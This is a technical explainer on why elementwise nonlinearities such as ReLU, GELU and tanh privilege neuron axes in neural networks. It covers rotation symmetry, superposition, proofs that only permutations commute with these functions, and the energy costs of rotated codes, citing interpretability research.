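# Why elementwise nonlinearities like ReLU and GELU favour storing features along neuron axes

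## Neurons, feature directions and rotations

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers, one per neuron. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how trained networks compute their answers, so they need to know where in those numbers a given piece of information is stored. Sometimes it is stored in a single neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the image classifier InceptionV1, whose early layers contain neurons that respond to curves, but adds that neurons with such a clear role seem to be rare in large language models. In other cases, the information is spread across many neurons and can only be recovered by combining their values.

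In a layer that only multiplies and adds, storing one feature per neuron is interchangeable with spreading each feature across several neurons. Almost every network also applies a nonlinear function to each neuron's value separately, which makes the two arrangements behave differently. How strongly the function favours one feature per neuron depends on its shape and on the range of values it receives.

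### One hidden layer

Take a layer with m neurons. Neuron k multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias:

zₖ = wₖ₁x₁ + wₖ₂x₂ + … + bₖ

This sum, zₖ, is the neuron's pre-activation. The layer applies a fixed function φ to it to get the neuron's activation, aₖ = φ(zₖ). The function φ is an elementwise nonlinearity, meaning that each aₖ depends only on zₖ. Without φ, stacked layers could compute only what a single layer can, because multiplying two matrices gives another matrix. The next layer takes weighted sums of the activations, and the linear map that recovers the features in this way is called the readout.

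Three such functions matter most here:

- ReLU(z) = max(0, z)
- GELU(z) = z Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable comes out at or below z
- SiLU(z) = z σ(z), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the sigmoid function

| z | −4 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| GELU | −0.00 | −0.05 | −0.16 | 0 | 0.84 | 1.95 | 4.00 |
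| SiLU | −0.07 | −0.24 | −0.27 | 0 | 0.73 | 1.76 | 3.93 |

ReLU consists of two straight pieces that meet in a corner at zero. GELU and SiLU round off the corner and nearly match ReLU far from zero. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, derived the GELU as the average output of a neuron that passes on its input z with probability Φ(z) and otherwise outputs zero. Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2017), in *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the SiLU for networks that learn to play games, and noted that it dips to about −0.28 near z = −1.28 before it rises.

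ReLU and GELU also have near-linear ranges, which are spans of pre-activations over which the function is straight or almost straight. If a pre-activation varies between −1 and 1 and the layer adds 10 to it, ReLU passes the variation through unchanged, and the next layer can subtract the 10. A constant added to move pre-activations into a near-linear range is called an offset.

Current language models are mostly transformers, which alternate attention blocks with feed-forward blocks. Attention blocks move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward blocks (MLPs) contain hidden layers of the kind just described. Early transformers used ReLU or GELU in these layers. According to *Prox* (2026), the most widely adopted design is now SwiGLU, a variant of the gated linear unit used in Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral. A SwiGLU block computes two sets of pre-activations from the same input,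 passes one set through SiLU and multiplies the result by the other set, neuron by neuron. The product for neuron k still depends only on that neuron's two pre-activations, so the operation remains elementwise. Functions with a corner at zero or a flat half still appear in recent work, such as *Training nGPT* (Loshchilov and Ginsburg, 2026), which discusses squared ReLU alongside GELU and SwiGLU when explaining how to scale MLP inputs.

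### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "there is a curve here", with a value that measures how strongly it is present. A fully satisfying definition is hard to find. Elhage and colleagues consider three and loosely settle on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they admit this is slightly circular.

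The working assumption is that each feature has a direction. Treat the m numbers in a layer as the coordinates of a point in m-dimensional space. Feature i then has a vector wᵢ in that space, its feature direction, and the layer holds the sum

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …

where fᵢ is the value of feature i. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, state this as the linear representation hypothesis, with an approximate equality in place of the exact one. Only the step from feature values to h has to be linear. Whether a text is in French can be a very complicated function of its characters. The best-known illustration comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words inside a language model: subtract the vector for "man" from the one for "king", add the one for "woman", and the result lies near "queen", as if gender had a direction of its own.

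A neuron axis is the direction along which only one neuron's activation changes, such as (1, 0, 0, …) for the first neuron. A feature is stored on a single neuron when its direction is a neuron axis.

### A code and its rotation

Leaving φ out for now, the simplest way to store two features in two neurons is to set w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1), so that the first neuron holds f₁ and the second holds f₂. This code is axis-aligned, meaning that each neuron carries at most one feature. Both neurons are also monosemantic, since each responds to one feature.

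Now turn both directions by 45 degrees. They become (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and the neurons hold

h₁ = (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and h₂ = (f₁ + f₂)/√2.

Each neuron now responds to both features. If the features are unrelated, both neurons are polysemantic, and someone who recorded only the second neuron could not tell which feature had changed its activation. The two neurons together still determine both features exactly, whatever their values. For example, when f₁ = 3 and f₂ = 1, the activations are h₁ ≈ 1.41 and h₂ ≈ 2.83, and the readouts (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and (h₂ − h₁)/√2 give back 3 and 1. The two feature directions are still at right angles, so neither feature affects the other's readout, and random noise of equal size on the two neurons causes no more error than before.

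This is a rotated code. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same 45-degree example to warn against judging a code by its neurons, since polysemantic responses can result from the choice of coordinates alone.

### Superposition is something else

Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, along directions that cannot all be orthogonal. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress five features of different importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80 percent of the time, it kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

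Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart. Suppose each direction has length 1, one feature is active with value 1, and each feature is read by taking the dot product of h with its direction. The readout is 1 for the active feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the two on the far side, although the true value of all four is zero. A ReLU on the readout removes the negative errors, and a slightly negative bias removes the 0.31. If all five features are equally active, however, their vectors cancel and h is zero, as it is when no feature is active. No decoder can distinguish these two inputs, so the pentagon works only because all five features are rarely active together.

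Overlap is unavoidable when there are more directions than dimensions. For d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, Shi and colleagues give a lower bound of d(d − m)/m on the sum of squared dot products over all ordered pairs of distinct directions. For five directions in a plane, the sum is therefore at least 7.5, and a regular pentagon reaches this minimum. For the rotated two-feature code, the sum is zero.

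Under the formal definition proposed by Prieto and colleagues, a set of features is in superposition if every feature overlaps with at least one other and some decoder recovers each of them to within a chosen tolerance. A rotated code does not meet the overlap condition because its feature directions are orthogonal, no matter how many features each neuron responds to. A polysemantic neuron in a trained network is therefore not by itself evidence of superposition. Researchers need to check the angles between feature directions, and they usually have to estimate those directions first.

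### Rotation symmetry in a toy model

The network behind the pentagon is worth writing out. Its input x is a list of n made-up features, each of which is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise uniformly random between 0 and 1. The model compresses them to m numbers and tries to rebuild them:

h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W has m rows and n columns, and column i is the direction of feature i. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. Training minimises the squared differences between x and x′, weighted by each feature's importance. The hidden layer h is linear, and the ReLU acts only on the outputs, which correspond to features.

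Let O be an orthogonal matrix, one that rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths, so that OᵀO is the identity matrix. Replace W by OW. Every hidden vector h turns into Oh, and every feature direction turns with it. The output, however, depends on W only through the product WᵀW, and

(OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀOᵀOW = WᵀW.

The new model gives the same output as the old one on every input, so it has the same loss, a property called rotation symmetry. A rotation in m dimensions has m(m − 1)/2 free angles (ten for m = 5), so each solution belongs to a continuous family of equally good ones. When the model keeps just m orthogonal features, some members of that family are axis-aligned, but the loss does not favour them. The individual entries of W are therefore not very informative, which is why Elhage and colleagues plot WᵀW for this model and rotate their two-dimensional solutions to a common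 orientation before comparing them.

The symmetry also holds when the two layers have separate weight matrices. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) show this in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* for a linear network, f(x) = W₂W₁x. If the hidden layer is rotated to OW₁x and the next weights become W₂O⁻¹, the function stays the same. With separate weights, any invertible matrix would work in place of O; the toy model allows only orthogonal ones because its readout has to be Wᵀ.

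Training can favour particular directions even when the loss does not. Plain gradient descent preserves the symmetry of the loss, because rotating the starting weights rotates every later step with them. Adam, a widely used optimiser, scales the update of each weight separately, so its updates depend on the coordinates. The effect may be visible in the residual stream, the running vector that each transformer block reads from and adds to. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) notes that neighbouring weights can absorb a rotation of this stream, but that special axes emerge there in practice, and cites earlier work that attributes them to Adam.

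### Three claims about neuron axes

An elementwise nonlinearity on the hidden layer breaks the architecture's rotational symmetry. Rotating the pre-activations, applying φ and rotating back does not in general give the same activations as applying φ alone, so the next weights can no longer undo the rotation. The neuron axes then form a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture treats them differently from other directions, whether or not any feature lies along them. MLP neurons have a privileged basis, and so does the version of the toy model that applies a ReLU to h. The privileged directions depend on where the function is applied. In one experiment, *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) applies tanh, another elementwise function, along a different set of vectors, and those vectors become the privileged ones.

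The neuron axes can differ from other directions without trained networks storing features along them. Whether the axes differ, whether axis-aligned storage is more efficient, and whether trained networks actually align features with neurons are separate questions that need different kinds of evidence.

The neuron axes differ from other directions because of the layer's formula, regardless of data or training. But this difference doesn't necessarily affect how well a code works. A ReLU layer whose pre-activations are all positive still has a privileged basis according to its formula, yet a rotated code works as well in it as an aligned one.

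To compare aligned and rotated storage, we fix the task, the features and the spread of pre-activations, then compare the loss of the best network that uses an aligned code with that of the best network that uses a rotated one. For the same function φ, the aligned network's loss can be much lower, slightly lower or no different, depending on the task, features and spread.

Whether features in a trained network align with neurons has to be measured, because the architecture can encourage alignment without guaranteeing it. Elhage and colleagues say of the incentive for features to align in a privileged basis, "This doesn't necessarily mean they will." When there are more features than neurons, each feature cannot be assigned a separate neuron.

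Weak alignment with the axes can also occur where no elementwise function acts. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) studied the residual streams of 12 language models. They matched each unit of one model to the most correlated unit of another, then rotated the axes at random and repeated the matching. The average correlation fell only slightly, from 0.27 to 0.25, but it fell in all 12 pairs of models. A rotation optimised for the matching did far better than the native axes. In a separate comparison of training checkpoints, the advantage of the native axes was close to zero at random initialisation and grew during training, so most of it is learned.

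*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) reports a different result for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. In a version retrained without the ReLU on its residual outputs, rotating those outputs did not make individual neurons less interpretable. The two studies measure different things in different networks, so their results need not conflict.

De Varda and colleagues call an axis privileged when it matches other models or known linguistic features better than a random direction does, so the term describes a finding about trained networks rather than their architecture. They also point out that a privileged axis need not be monosemantic, because a unit can respond to several things and still carry more information about one of them than a random mixture of units would.

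## Which rotations an elementwise nonlinearity respects

An elementwise nonlinearity between two layers prevents the second layer's weights from undoing most rotations of the first. A simple test identifies the few rotations they can still undo.

### The test

Write F(z) for the vector of activations (φ(z₁), …, φ(zₘ)). To rotate the pre-activations, multiply the layer's weights and biases by an orthogonal matrix R. The pre-activations change from z to Rz, and the activations change from F(z) to F(Rz). Suppose that

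F(Rz) = R F(z) for every z.

Then the new activations are the old ones rotated by R, and the next layer gives the same output as before if we replace its weights V with VR⁻¹. Mathematicians say that F commutes with R, or is equivariant under R.

The 45-degree rotation from the two-feature code has columns (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). It fails this test for ReLU because the two sides of the equation differ at z = (0, 1), where F(Rz) = (0, 0.71) and R F(z) = (−0.71, 0.71). Both sides equal (0.71, 0.71) at z = (1, 0), but the test requires them to match for every z.

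This test is slightly stricter than necessary, because the next weights could undo the change with some matrix other than R⁻¹. It is enough that F(Rz) = B F(z) for some invertible B. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* uses this looser condition. For ReLU, GELU, SiLU and tanh, it allows no additional rotations.

### ReLU

A permutation matrix, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere, commutes with every elementwise function φ. It only reorders the neurons, and since they all use the same φ, applying φ before or after the reordering gives the same result.

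For ReLU, no other orthogonal matrix passes. Let eⱼ be the vector with a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere, so that Reⱼ is column j of R. ReLU leaves 0 and 1 unchanged, so F(eⱼ) = eⱼ, and at z = eⱼ the test becomes

F(Reⱼ) = Reⱼ.

ReLU therefore leaves column j as it is, which means that the column has no negative entries. This holds for every j.

Now take two different columns, j and k. They are orthogonal, so

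R₁ⱼR₁ₖ + R₂ⱼR₂ₖ + … + RₘⱼRₘₖ = 0.

No term in this sum is negative, so every term is zero, and no row can have nonzero entries in both columns. Each of the m columns needs at least one nonzero entry, and there are only m rows, so each column has exactly one. That entry is 1, because the column has length 1 and no negative entries. A nonnegative orthogonal matrix is therefore always a permutation matrix.

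The looser test gives the same result. At z = −eⱼ all the activations are zero, so B F(z) is zero for any B. Then F(−Reⱼ) must be zero too, which again rules out negative entries in column j. The rest of the proof is unchanged. After any rotation that isn't a permutation, no linear map can recover the old activations from the new ones for every z.

### GELU and SiLU

GELU and SiLU don't leave 1 unchanged, so this proof doesn't carry over. Their behaviour near zero gives another one. For small z,

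GELU(z) = z/2 + 0.399z² + …
SiLU(z) = z/2 + 0.25z² + …

where the remaining terms shrink faster than z². Put these into the test and compare the two sides for very small z. The linear terms match for any R, as they would in a linear layer. The quadratic terms match only if, for every neuron i and every z,

(Σⱼ Rᵢⱼzⱼ)² = Σⱼ Rᵢⱼzⱼ².

Multiplying out the left side gives cross terms 2RᵢⱼRᵢₖzⱼzₖ, and the right side has none. So RᵢⱼRᵢₖ = 0 whenever j and k differ, and row i has at most one nonzero entry. Matching the coefficients of zⱼ² gives Rᵢⱼ² = Rᵢⱼ, so any nonzero entry is 1. Because R is invertible, no row is all zeros and no two rows are equal, so R is a permutation matrix.

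The proof uses invertibility but not orthogonality, so it also excludes every other invertible matrix. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) include this result in a lemma in *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, and trace the lemma to work on tanh networks in the early 1990s. The looser test again gives the same result, because matching the linear terms forces B = R.

The argument uses only pre-activations very close to zero, so scaling down the inputs never restores the symmetry exactly, although it does make the quadratic term small relative to the linear one.

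### Sign flips, rescaling and gates

The expansion tanh(z) = z − z³/3 + … has no quadratic term, so we compare cubic terms instead. This again leaves one nonzero entry per row, but the entry now has to satisfy Rᵢⱼ³ = Rᵢⱼ, which allows −1 as well as 1. Tanh commutes with these sign flips because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). With two neurons, a tanh layer therefore commutes with quarter turns, while a ReLU, GELU or SiLU layer commutes only with the trivial rotation, since swapping the two axes is a reflection.

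ReLU also allows each neuron to be rescaled. For any c > 0, ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z), so multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by c has no effect if the readout divides by c. This rescaling stretches the axes, so it isn't a rotation. GELU satisfies the scaling equation only approximately. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models* measures the gap between GELU(λz) and λ GELU(z) for normally distributed z with variance 1, and finds a root-mean-square value of about 0.127λ when λ is large.

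In a SwiGLU block, the activation of neuron k is SiLU(uₖ)vₖ. The factor vₖ enters linearly, so as Li and colleagues point out, the block can rescale vₖ by any nonzero number, positive or negative, and let the readout compensate. Rotating u and v together fails in the same way as before. Near zero the product is approximately uₖvₖ/2, and the test requires

(Σⱼ Rᵢⱼuⱼ)(Σₖ Rᵢₖvₖ) = Σⱼ Rᵢⱼuⱼvⱼ,

which only permutations satisfy. There is no linear term to dominate this one when both u and v are small.

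| Function | Orthogonal matrices that pass | Other invertible matrices that pass |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | permutations | permutations with positive rescaling |
| GELU, SiLU | permutations | none |
| tanh | permutations with sign flips | none |

Is there some less common elementwise function that would let a mixing rotation through? *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models* proves that there isn't, for any function that is not a straight line and has a derivative except at finitely many points. The proof takes the looser test for a general matrix A, φ(Σₖ Aᵢₖzₖ) = Σₖ Bᵢₖφ(zₖ), and differentiates it with respect to zⱼ:

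Aᵢⱼ φ′(Σₖ Aᵢₖzₖ) = Bᵢⱼ φ′(zⱼ).

If row i of A had two nonzero entries, Aᵢⱼ and Aᵢₖ, we could hold zⱼ fixed and vary zₖ. The right side would stay constant while the argument of φ′ on the left ran through all real numbers. The slope φ′ would then be the same everywhere, which contradicts the assumption that φ is nonlinear. So A can have only one nonzero entry per row, which means it only reorders neurons and multiplies each by a number.

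In *A Characterization Theorem for Equivariant Networks with Point-wise Activations*, Pacini, Dong and colleagues (2024) classify the matrices that pass the stricter test for all continuous functions, differentiable or not. It follows that no continuous family of rotations passes, however small the angles. This matters to engineers who want a network's internal vectors to rotate with its input, for example when processing three-dimensional shapes. If every layer of such a network must be exactly equivariant and uses an elementwise function, the network's output can't change when the input rotates. That is acceptable for classifying an object but not for tasks whose output should rotate with it.

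The matrices that pass can only move a feature to another neuron or change its sign or scale, so each neuron in an axis-aligned code still carries at most one feature.

### Groups of neurons

The test treats all m pre-activations as free to vary independently, which they need not be. ReLU, GELU and SiLU all satisfy

φ(z) − φ(−z) = z.

A pair of neurons with opposite incoming weights and biases can therefore pass on a value exactly, if the readout subtracts one activation from the other. A layer of such pairs can transmit a whole vector z, using two neurons for each component. If the pairs carry Rz instead of z, the readout can recover Rz and undo the rotation with no error.

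Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, catalogue symmetries that involve groups of neurons, including those that arise when φ is the sum of an even function and a linear one, as it is here. On XOR, where the output is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, they show that ReLU networks with spare neurons can compute exactly the same function even though their patterns of similarity between inputs are almost uncorrelated. So although the proofs above rule out a general-purpose rotation of a layer, a network with spare neurons can rearrange what it stores in other ways.

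### Nonlinear functions that commute with every rotation

Nonlinearity alone doesn't single out the neuron axes. Consider the function

F(z) = tanh(|z|) z/|z|, with F(0) = 0,

where |z| is the length of z. It shortens a vector without changing its direction. A rotation preserves length, so

F(Rz) = tanh(|z|) Rz/|z| = R F(z)

for every orthogonal R. Bird (2026), in *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies*, calls activation functions that commute with all orthogonal matrices isotropic, and gives their general form as σ(|z|) z/|z|, where σ is any nonlinear function of one number.

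To see why they take this form, let S be the orthogonal matrix that fixes z and reverses every direction perpendicular to it. Then F(z) = F(Sz) = S F(z), so F(z) has no component perpendicular to z and must be a multiple of it. A rotation can take any vector to any other of the same length, so that multiple can depend only on the length of z.

Isotropic tanh and elementwise tanh are identical along the neuron axes, which is why Bird (2025) uses them as a matched pair in the experiments in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*. They differ away from the axes. Elementwise tanh sends (1, 1) to (0.76, 0.76), while isotropic tanh sends it to (0.63, 0.63). Isotropic tanh sends (1, 0) to (0.76, 0), so changing the second neuron's pre-activation from 1 to 0 raises the first neuron's activation from 0.63 to 0.76. Applying a nonlinear function to each coordinate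 separately breaks the rotation symmetry.

RMSNorm, which many transformer language models apply before each block, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. Li and colleagues note that RMSNorm without its learned per-coordinate scaling factors commutes with every orthogonal matrix, and that two compression methods, SliceGPT and QuaRot, rely on this property to rotate the residual stream.

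In a network with isotropic activations, the choice of which directions serve as neuron axes is largely arbitrary. Any weight matrix W can be written as RΛQᵀ, where R and Q are orthogonal and Λ is zero off its diagonal. In Bird's construction, the neighbouring layers absorb R and Q, which leaves a middle layer where each neuron connects to just one neuron in the next. The network still computes the same function, whereas with ReLU or GELU the same substitution would generally change the output.

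### What the proofs leave open

The test is all-or-nothing, so it doesn't measure how much a rotation matters. For example, leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a fixed slope, where ReLU sets them to zero. With a slope of 0.999, leaky ReLU is almost the identity function, and a rotation would hardly change what the network computes. Yet exactly the same matrices pass the test for leaky ReLU as for ReLU.

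The test also covers every possible z, but only the pre-activations that the data produce matter to a given network. For ReLU and the 45-degree rotation, F(Rz) = R F(z) holds on a quarter of the plane, made up of the wedges z₁ ≥ z₂ ≥ 0 and z₁ ≤ z₂ ≤ 0. If all the pre-activations fell in the first wedge, the rotation would commute with ReLU on all of them.

Nor do the proofs show that the axes are the better place for features. Take φ(z) = z², which commutes only with permutations, and suppose the task is to output the product f₁f₂ of two features. An axis-aligned code gives the activations f₁² and f₂². These stay the same when f₁ changes sign, but the product doesn't, so no readout can compute it. The rotated code, with h₁ = (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and h₂ = (f₁ + f₂)/√2, gives

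h₂² − h₁² = 2f₁f₂,

and the readout only has to halve the difference. For this task the broken symmetry favours the diagonals. ReLU behaves in a similar way if the task is to output ReLU(f₁ − f₂), which a single neuron that mixes the two features can compute.

Bounded functions can favour diagonals for another reason. Tanh keeps every activation between −1 and 1, so an activation vector along an axis has a length below 1, while one pointing to a corner of the cube can have a length approaching √m. If a network benefits from widely separated activation vectors, training might therefore push them towards the corners. Bird trained small tanh autoencoders, which are networks that compress an input and rebuild it. Their internal vectors clustered along axes and diagonals, and in one of five runs along diagonals only.

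The best directions therefore depend on what the next layer has to compute from the activations. The case for neuron axes concerns one task, in which the layer holds several features and the readout has to return the value of each.

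## What it costs a ReLU layer to store features in a rotated basis

Suppose a ReLU layer with two neurons has to store two features, f₁ and f₂, so that a linear readout can recover both. Each feature ranges from 0 (absent) to 1.

In an axis-aligned code, the pre-activations are just f₁ and f₂. ReLU leaves them unchanged, and the readout copies each activation to the output. Rotating this code by 45 degrees gives the pre-activations

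z₁ = (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and z₂ = (f₁ + f₂)/√2.

The second is never negative, but z₁ is negative whenever f₂ is larger than f₁, and ReLU then replaces it with zero. How much harm this does depends on whether the two features occur together.

### One feature at a time

When only feature 1 is present, with value s, both activations equal s/√2. When only feature 2 is present, the activations are 0 and s/√2. A linear readout can still recover both features exactly:

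f₁′ = √2 a₁
f₂′ = √2 (a₂ − a₁)

This is the only exact linear readout here. Its squared weights add up to 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, compared with 2 for the aligned code's readout. In a purely linear layer the total for the rotated code would also be 2, so the whole difference is due to ReLU.

Large readout weights amplify noise. If each activation carries independent noise of variance v, the total squared error is v times the sum of the squared weights, which is three times as large for the rotated code as for the aligned one. Weight decay, the common practice of shrinking every weight slightly at each training step, also works against large weights. The rotated code has smaller activations, whose squares add up to 1.5 over the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), compared with 2 for the aligned code. A network could therefore scale its activations up and its readout weights down. Such scaling doesn't change the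 product of the summed squared activations and the summed squared weights, which is 9 for the rotated code and 4 for the aligned one.

The rotated basis needs larger readout weights because ReLU reduces the angle between the two activation vectors. It moves feature 2's vector from (−0.71, 0.71) to (0, 0.71), only 45 degrees from feature 1's vector, and separating vectors that are closer together takes larger weights. Two nonnegative vectors are orthogonal only if no neuron is active in both. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this result for categories that occur one at a time and equally often. The proof fixes the sum of squared readout weights and assumes that the target outputs for different categories are orthogonal and equally long. Under these conditions, the nonnegative code with the smallest activations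 gives each neuron at most one category.

### Two features at once

If both features equal 1, the rotated pre-activations are (0, √2), and the readout above returns (0, 2) instead of (1, 1). In general it returns

f₁′ = f₁ − m and f₂′ = f₂ + m,

where m is the smaller of f₁ and f₂. The total is right, but the readout credits part of feature 1 to feature 2.

The inputs (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) both produce the activations (0, 0.71), so no readout of those activations can distinguish the two inputs.

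Whether the loss matters depends on how often both features are present at once. Suppose each is present with probability p, independently of the other, and has a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 when present. The average squared error is then p²/3, while the sum of the features' squares averages 2p/3. The error is therefore a fraction p/2 of the signal, or 2.5 percent for features that are present 5 percent of the time. For frequent features, a different readout would do somewhat better, though none would be exact.

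### Avoiding the error with an offset

The layer can avoid the error by adding an offset of 1/√2 to the first neuron. Its pre-activation then ranges from 0 to √2, so ReLU never changes it. The readout can subtract the constant and undo the rotation, which recovers every combination of features exactly. The sum of the squared readout weights falls back to 2.

The offset increases the layer's energy, which is the sum of its squared activations averaged over inputs. If the two features have the same average value, the rotated code with its offset has exactly 0.5 more energy than the aligned code. For features that are always present and uniform between 0 and 1, the energy rises from 0.67 to 1.17. If they are present only 5 percent of the time, it rises from 0.033 to 0.533, a factor of 16, because the offset is there even when both features are absent. When features are rare, the offset is therefore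 large relative to the signal, and the error from leaving it out is small.

Firing uses energy, so biological neurons have a reason to limit their activity. In machine learning, as Whittington and colleagues point out, penalties on activations are less common than penalties on weights. Weight decay alone penalizes an offset only through the biases, and only if the decay applies to them. Some small trained networks do learn an offset. The energy argument that follows therefore applies most strongly to networks with an explicit activity penalty.

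### Signed features

A single ReLU neuron needs an offset to represent a feature that can be negative, even when the feature is aligned with the neuron's axis. Whittington and colleagues calculated how much larger the offset has to be when the neuron mixes several such features.

Take independent features with mean zero, variance σ² and values from −r to r. A neuron with weights w₁, …, wₖ has the pre-activation w₁f₁ + … + wₖfₖ before any offset. Because the features are independent, they can all take their least favourable values together, so the lowest pre-activation is

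−r(|w₁| + … + |wₖ|).

The offset has to equal r times the L1 norm of the weights, which is the sum of their absolute values. For example, a neuron that computes 0.8f₁ − 0.6f₂ needs an offset of 1.4r. A neuron that carries only f₁, with weight 1, has a weight vector of the same length but needs an offset of only r. For weight vectors of a fixed length, the L1 norm is smallest when exactly one weight is nonzero, and it reaches its maximum of √k times that value when all k weights are equal in size.

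A neuron's energy is its variance plus its squared offset. Adding this up over a layer whose activations have total variance C gives

energy = (1 + r²/σ²)C + r² Σ |wᵢ||wⱼ|,

where the sum runs over all neurons and, within each neuron, over all ordered pairs of different features. The first part is the same for every code with variance C. The second part is zero only if each neuron has at most one nonzero weight, so the lowest-energy codes are exactly the axis-aligned ones. The variance has to be fixed because otherwise the layer could lower its energy to zero by representing nothing.

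For two features uniform on [−1, 1] and two neurons, the variances add up to 2/3 at any angle. The aligned code has offsets of 1 and 1, for an energy of 2/3 + 2 = 8/3. At 45 degrees both offsets are √2, and the energy is 2/3 + 4 = 14/3. At an angle θ between 0 and 90 degrees it is 8/3 + 2 sin 2θ:

| Rotation | 0° | 5° | 15° | 30° | 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 2.67 | 3.01 | 3.67 | 4.40 | 4.67 |

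For small rotations, energy rises in proportion to the angle. A 5-degree rotation already causes 17 percent of the increase seen at 45 degrees.

Whittington and colleagues extend this to layers whose input is a linear mixture of the features. The readout has to reproduce that mixture exactly with a fixed sum of squared weights. If the mixture keeps the features orthogonal and equally scaled, the lowest-energy linear code is again axis-aligned. Mixing a few features at random into many dimensions approximately satisfies this condition.

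### Pairs of neurons remove the preference

Jacob Zavatone-Veth found that the published version of that extension left out a necessary assumption. The corrected version requires the activations to be a linear function of the features plus a constant, and it includes a counterexample that shows why the assumption is needed.

The counterexample uses four ReLU neurons for two features, each uniform on [−1, 1]. Let u and v be the features after a 45-degree rotation, and let the activations be

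ReLU(u), ReLU(−u), ReLU(v), ReLU(−v).

These are the pairs with opposite weights from the previous section, so the readout recovers u and v exactly without any offset. Every neuron mixes both features, but the energy is only 2/3 because ReLU(u)² + ReLU(−u)² = u². The best linear code with the same number of neurons and the same squared readout weights (which total 4 here) has an energy of 4/3. Whittington and colleagues also prove that no nonnegative code with those readout weights has an energy below 2/3.

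The paired code has the same energy at every angle, since u² + v² = f₁² + f₂² for every rotation, and its squared readout weights total 4 whether or not the pairs are aligned with the neuron axes. The energy argument therefore favours neuron axes for signed features when a layer has to use offsets to keep them linear, for example because it has too few neurons to use two per feature.

*Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) gives a related analysis of when it is optimal to split a variable into an ON channel and an OFF channel. Splitting is optimal for dense codes such as the retina's, but not for sparse codes such as the cortex's. ON/OFF pairs may therefore be less useful in layers with many rarely active features.

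### Smaller offsets

The full offset prevents clipping even for the worst combination of features, which may be very rare. Consider a neuron that mixes 16 independent features, each uniform on [−1, 1], with equal weights of 1/4. Its full offset is 4, but its pre-activation has a standard deviation of 0.58. An offset of three standard deviations, or 1.73, would clip roughly one input in a thousand and reduce the squared offset from 16 to 3, compared with 1 for an aligned neuron. In a real network that can work with occasional clipping, mixing would still require a larger squared offset, but the increase would be far smaller than the theorem implies.

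The worst combination of feature values may also never occur. Suppose two features each range from −1 to 1 but always satisfy |f₁| + |f₂| ≤ 1, so they are never extreme together. The lowest value of (f₁ + f₂)/√2 is then −0.71 instead of −1.41. The squared offsets of the 45-degree code now add up to 1, which is less than the 2 that the aligned code still needs.

In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) work out exactly when this happens in linear codes with nonnegative activations. It depends on the data's extreme points and the correlations between pairs of features. If every pair of features reaches all four combinations of its extreme values, the best code is aligned, even if the features are correlated. In one of their datasets, removing a single data point changed the best code from aligned to mixed.

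The same pattern appears in trained ReLU networks with penalties on activations and weights. One network was trained on images with a single lit pixel to output which of nine regions the pixel was in and where it lay within that region. When the two outputs were independent, the hidden neurons specialised in one or the other. Removing the extreme combinations from the training data made neurons respond to both, but removing the combinations along the diagonal did not, even though it changed the data more.

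### Networks trained with an activity penalty

Whittington and colleagues tested their theory on linear networks with one hidden layer. They drew six independent features uniformly between 0 and 1, gave the network a random rotation of them as input, and trained it to output random linear combinations of the features. The training set had 200,000 examples and the hidden layer had 188 neurons. The loss penalised negative activations, squared activations and squared weights.

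With all three penalties, separate groups of neurons represented the six features. Leaving out any one penalty produced neurons that mixed features, in results averaged over five random seeds.

Replacing these penalties with one on absolute activations, a standard way to encourage sparse activity, did not align the neurons. For two uniform features on [−1, 1] and no offset, the average absolute activation per neuron is 0.50 in the aligned code and 0.47 in the 45-degree code, so this penalty favours mixing. In an autoencoder trained on six categories that occur one at a time, however, either the sparsity penalty or the original penalties produced neurons that each responded to a single category.

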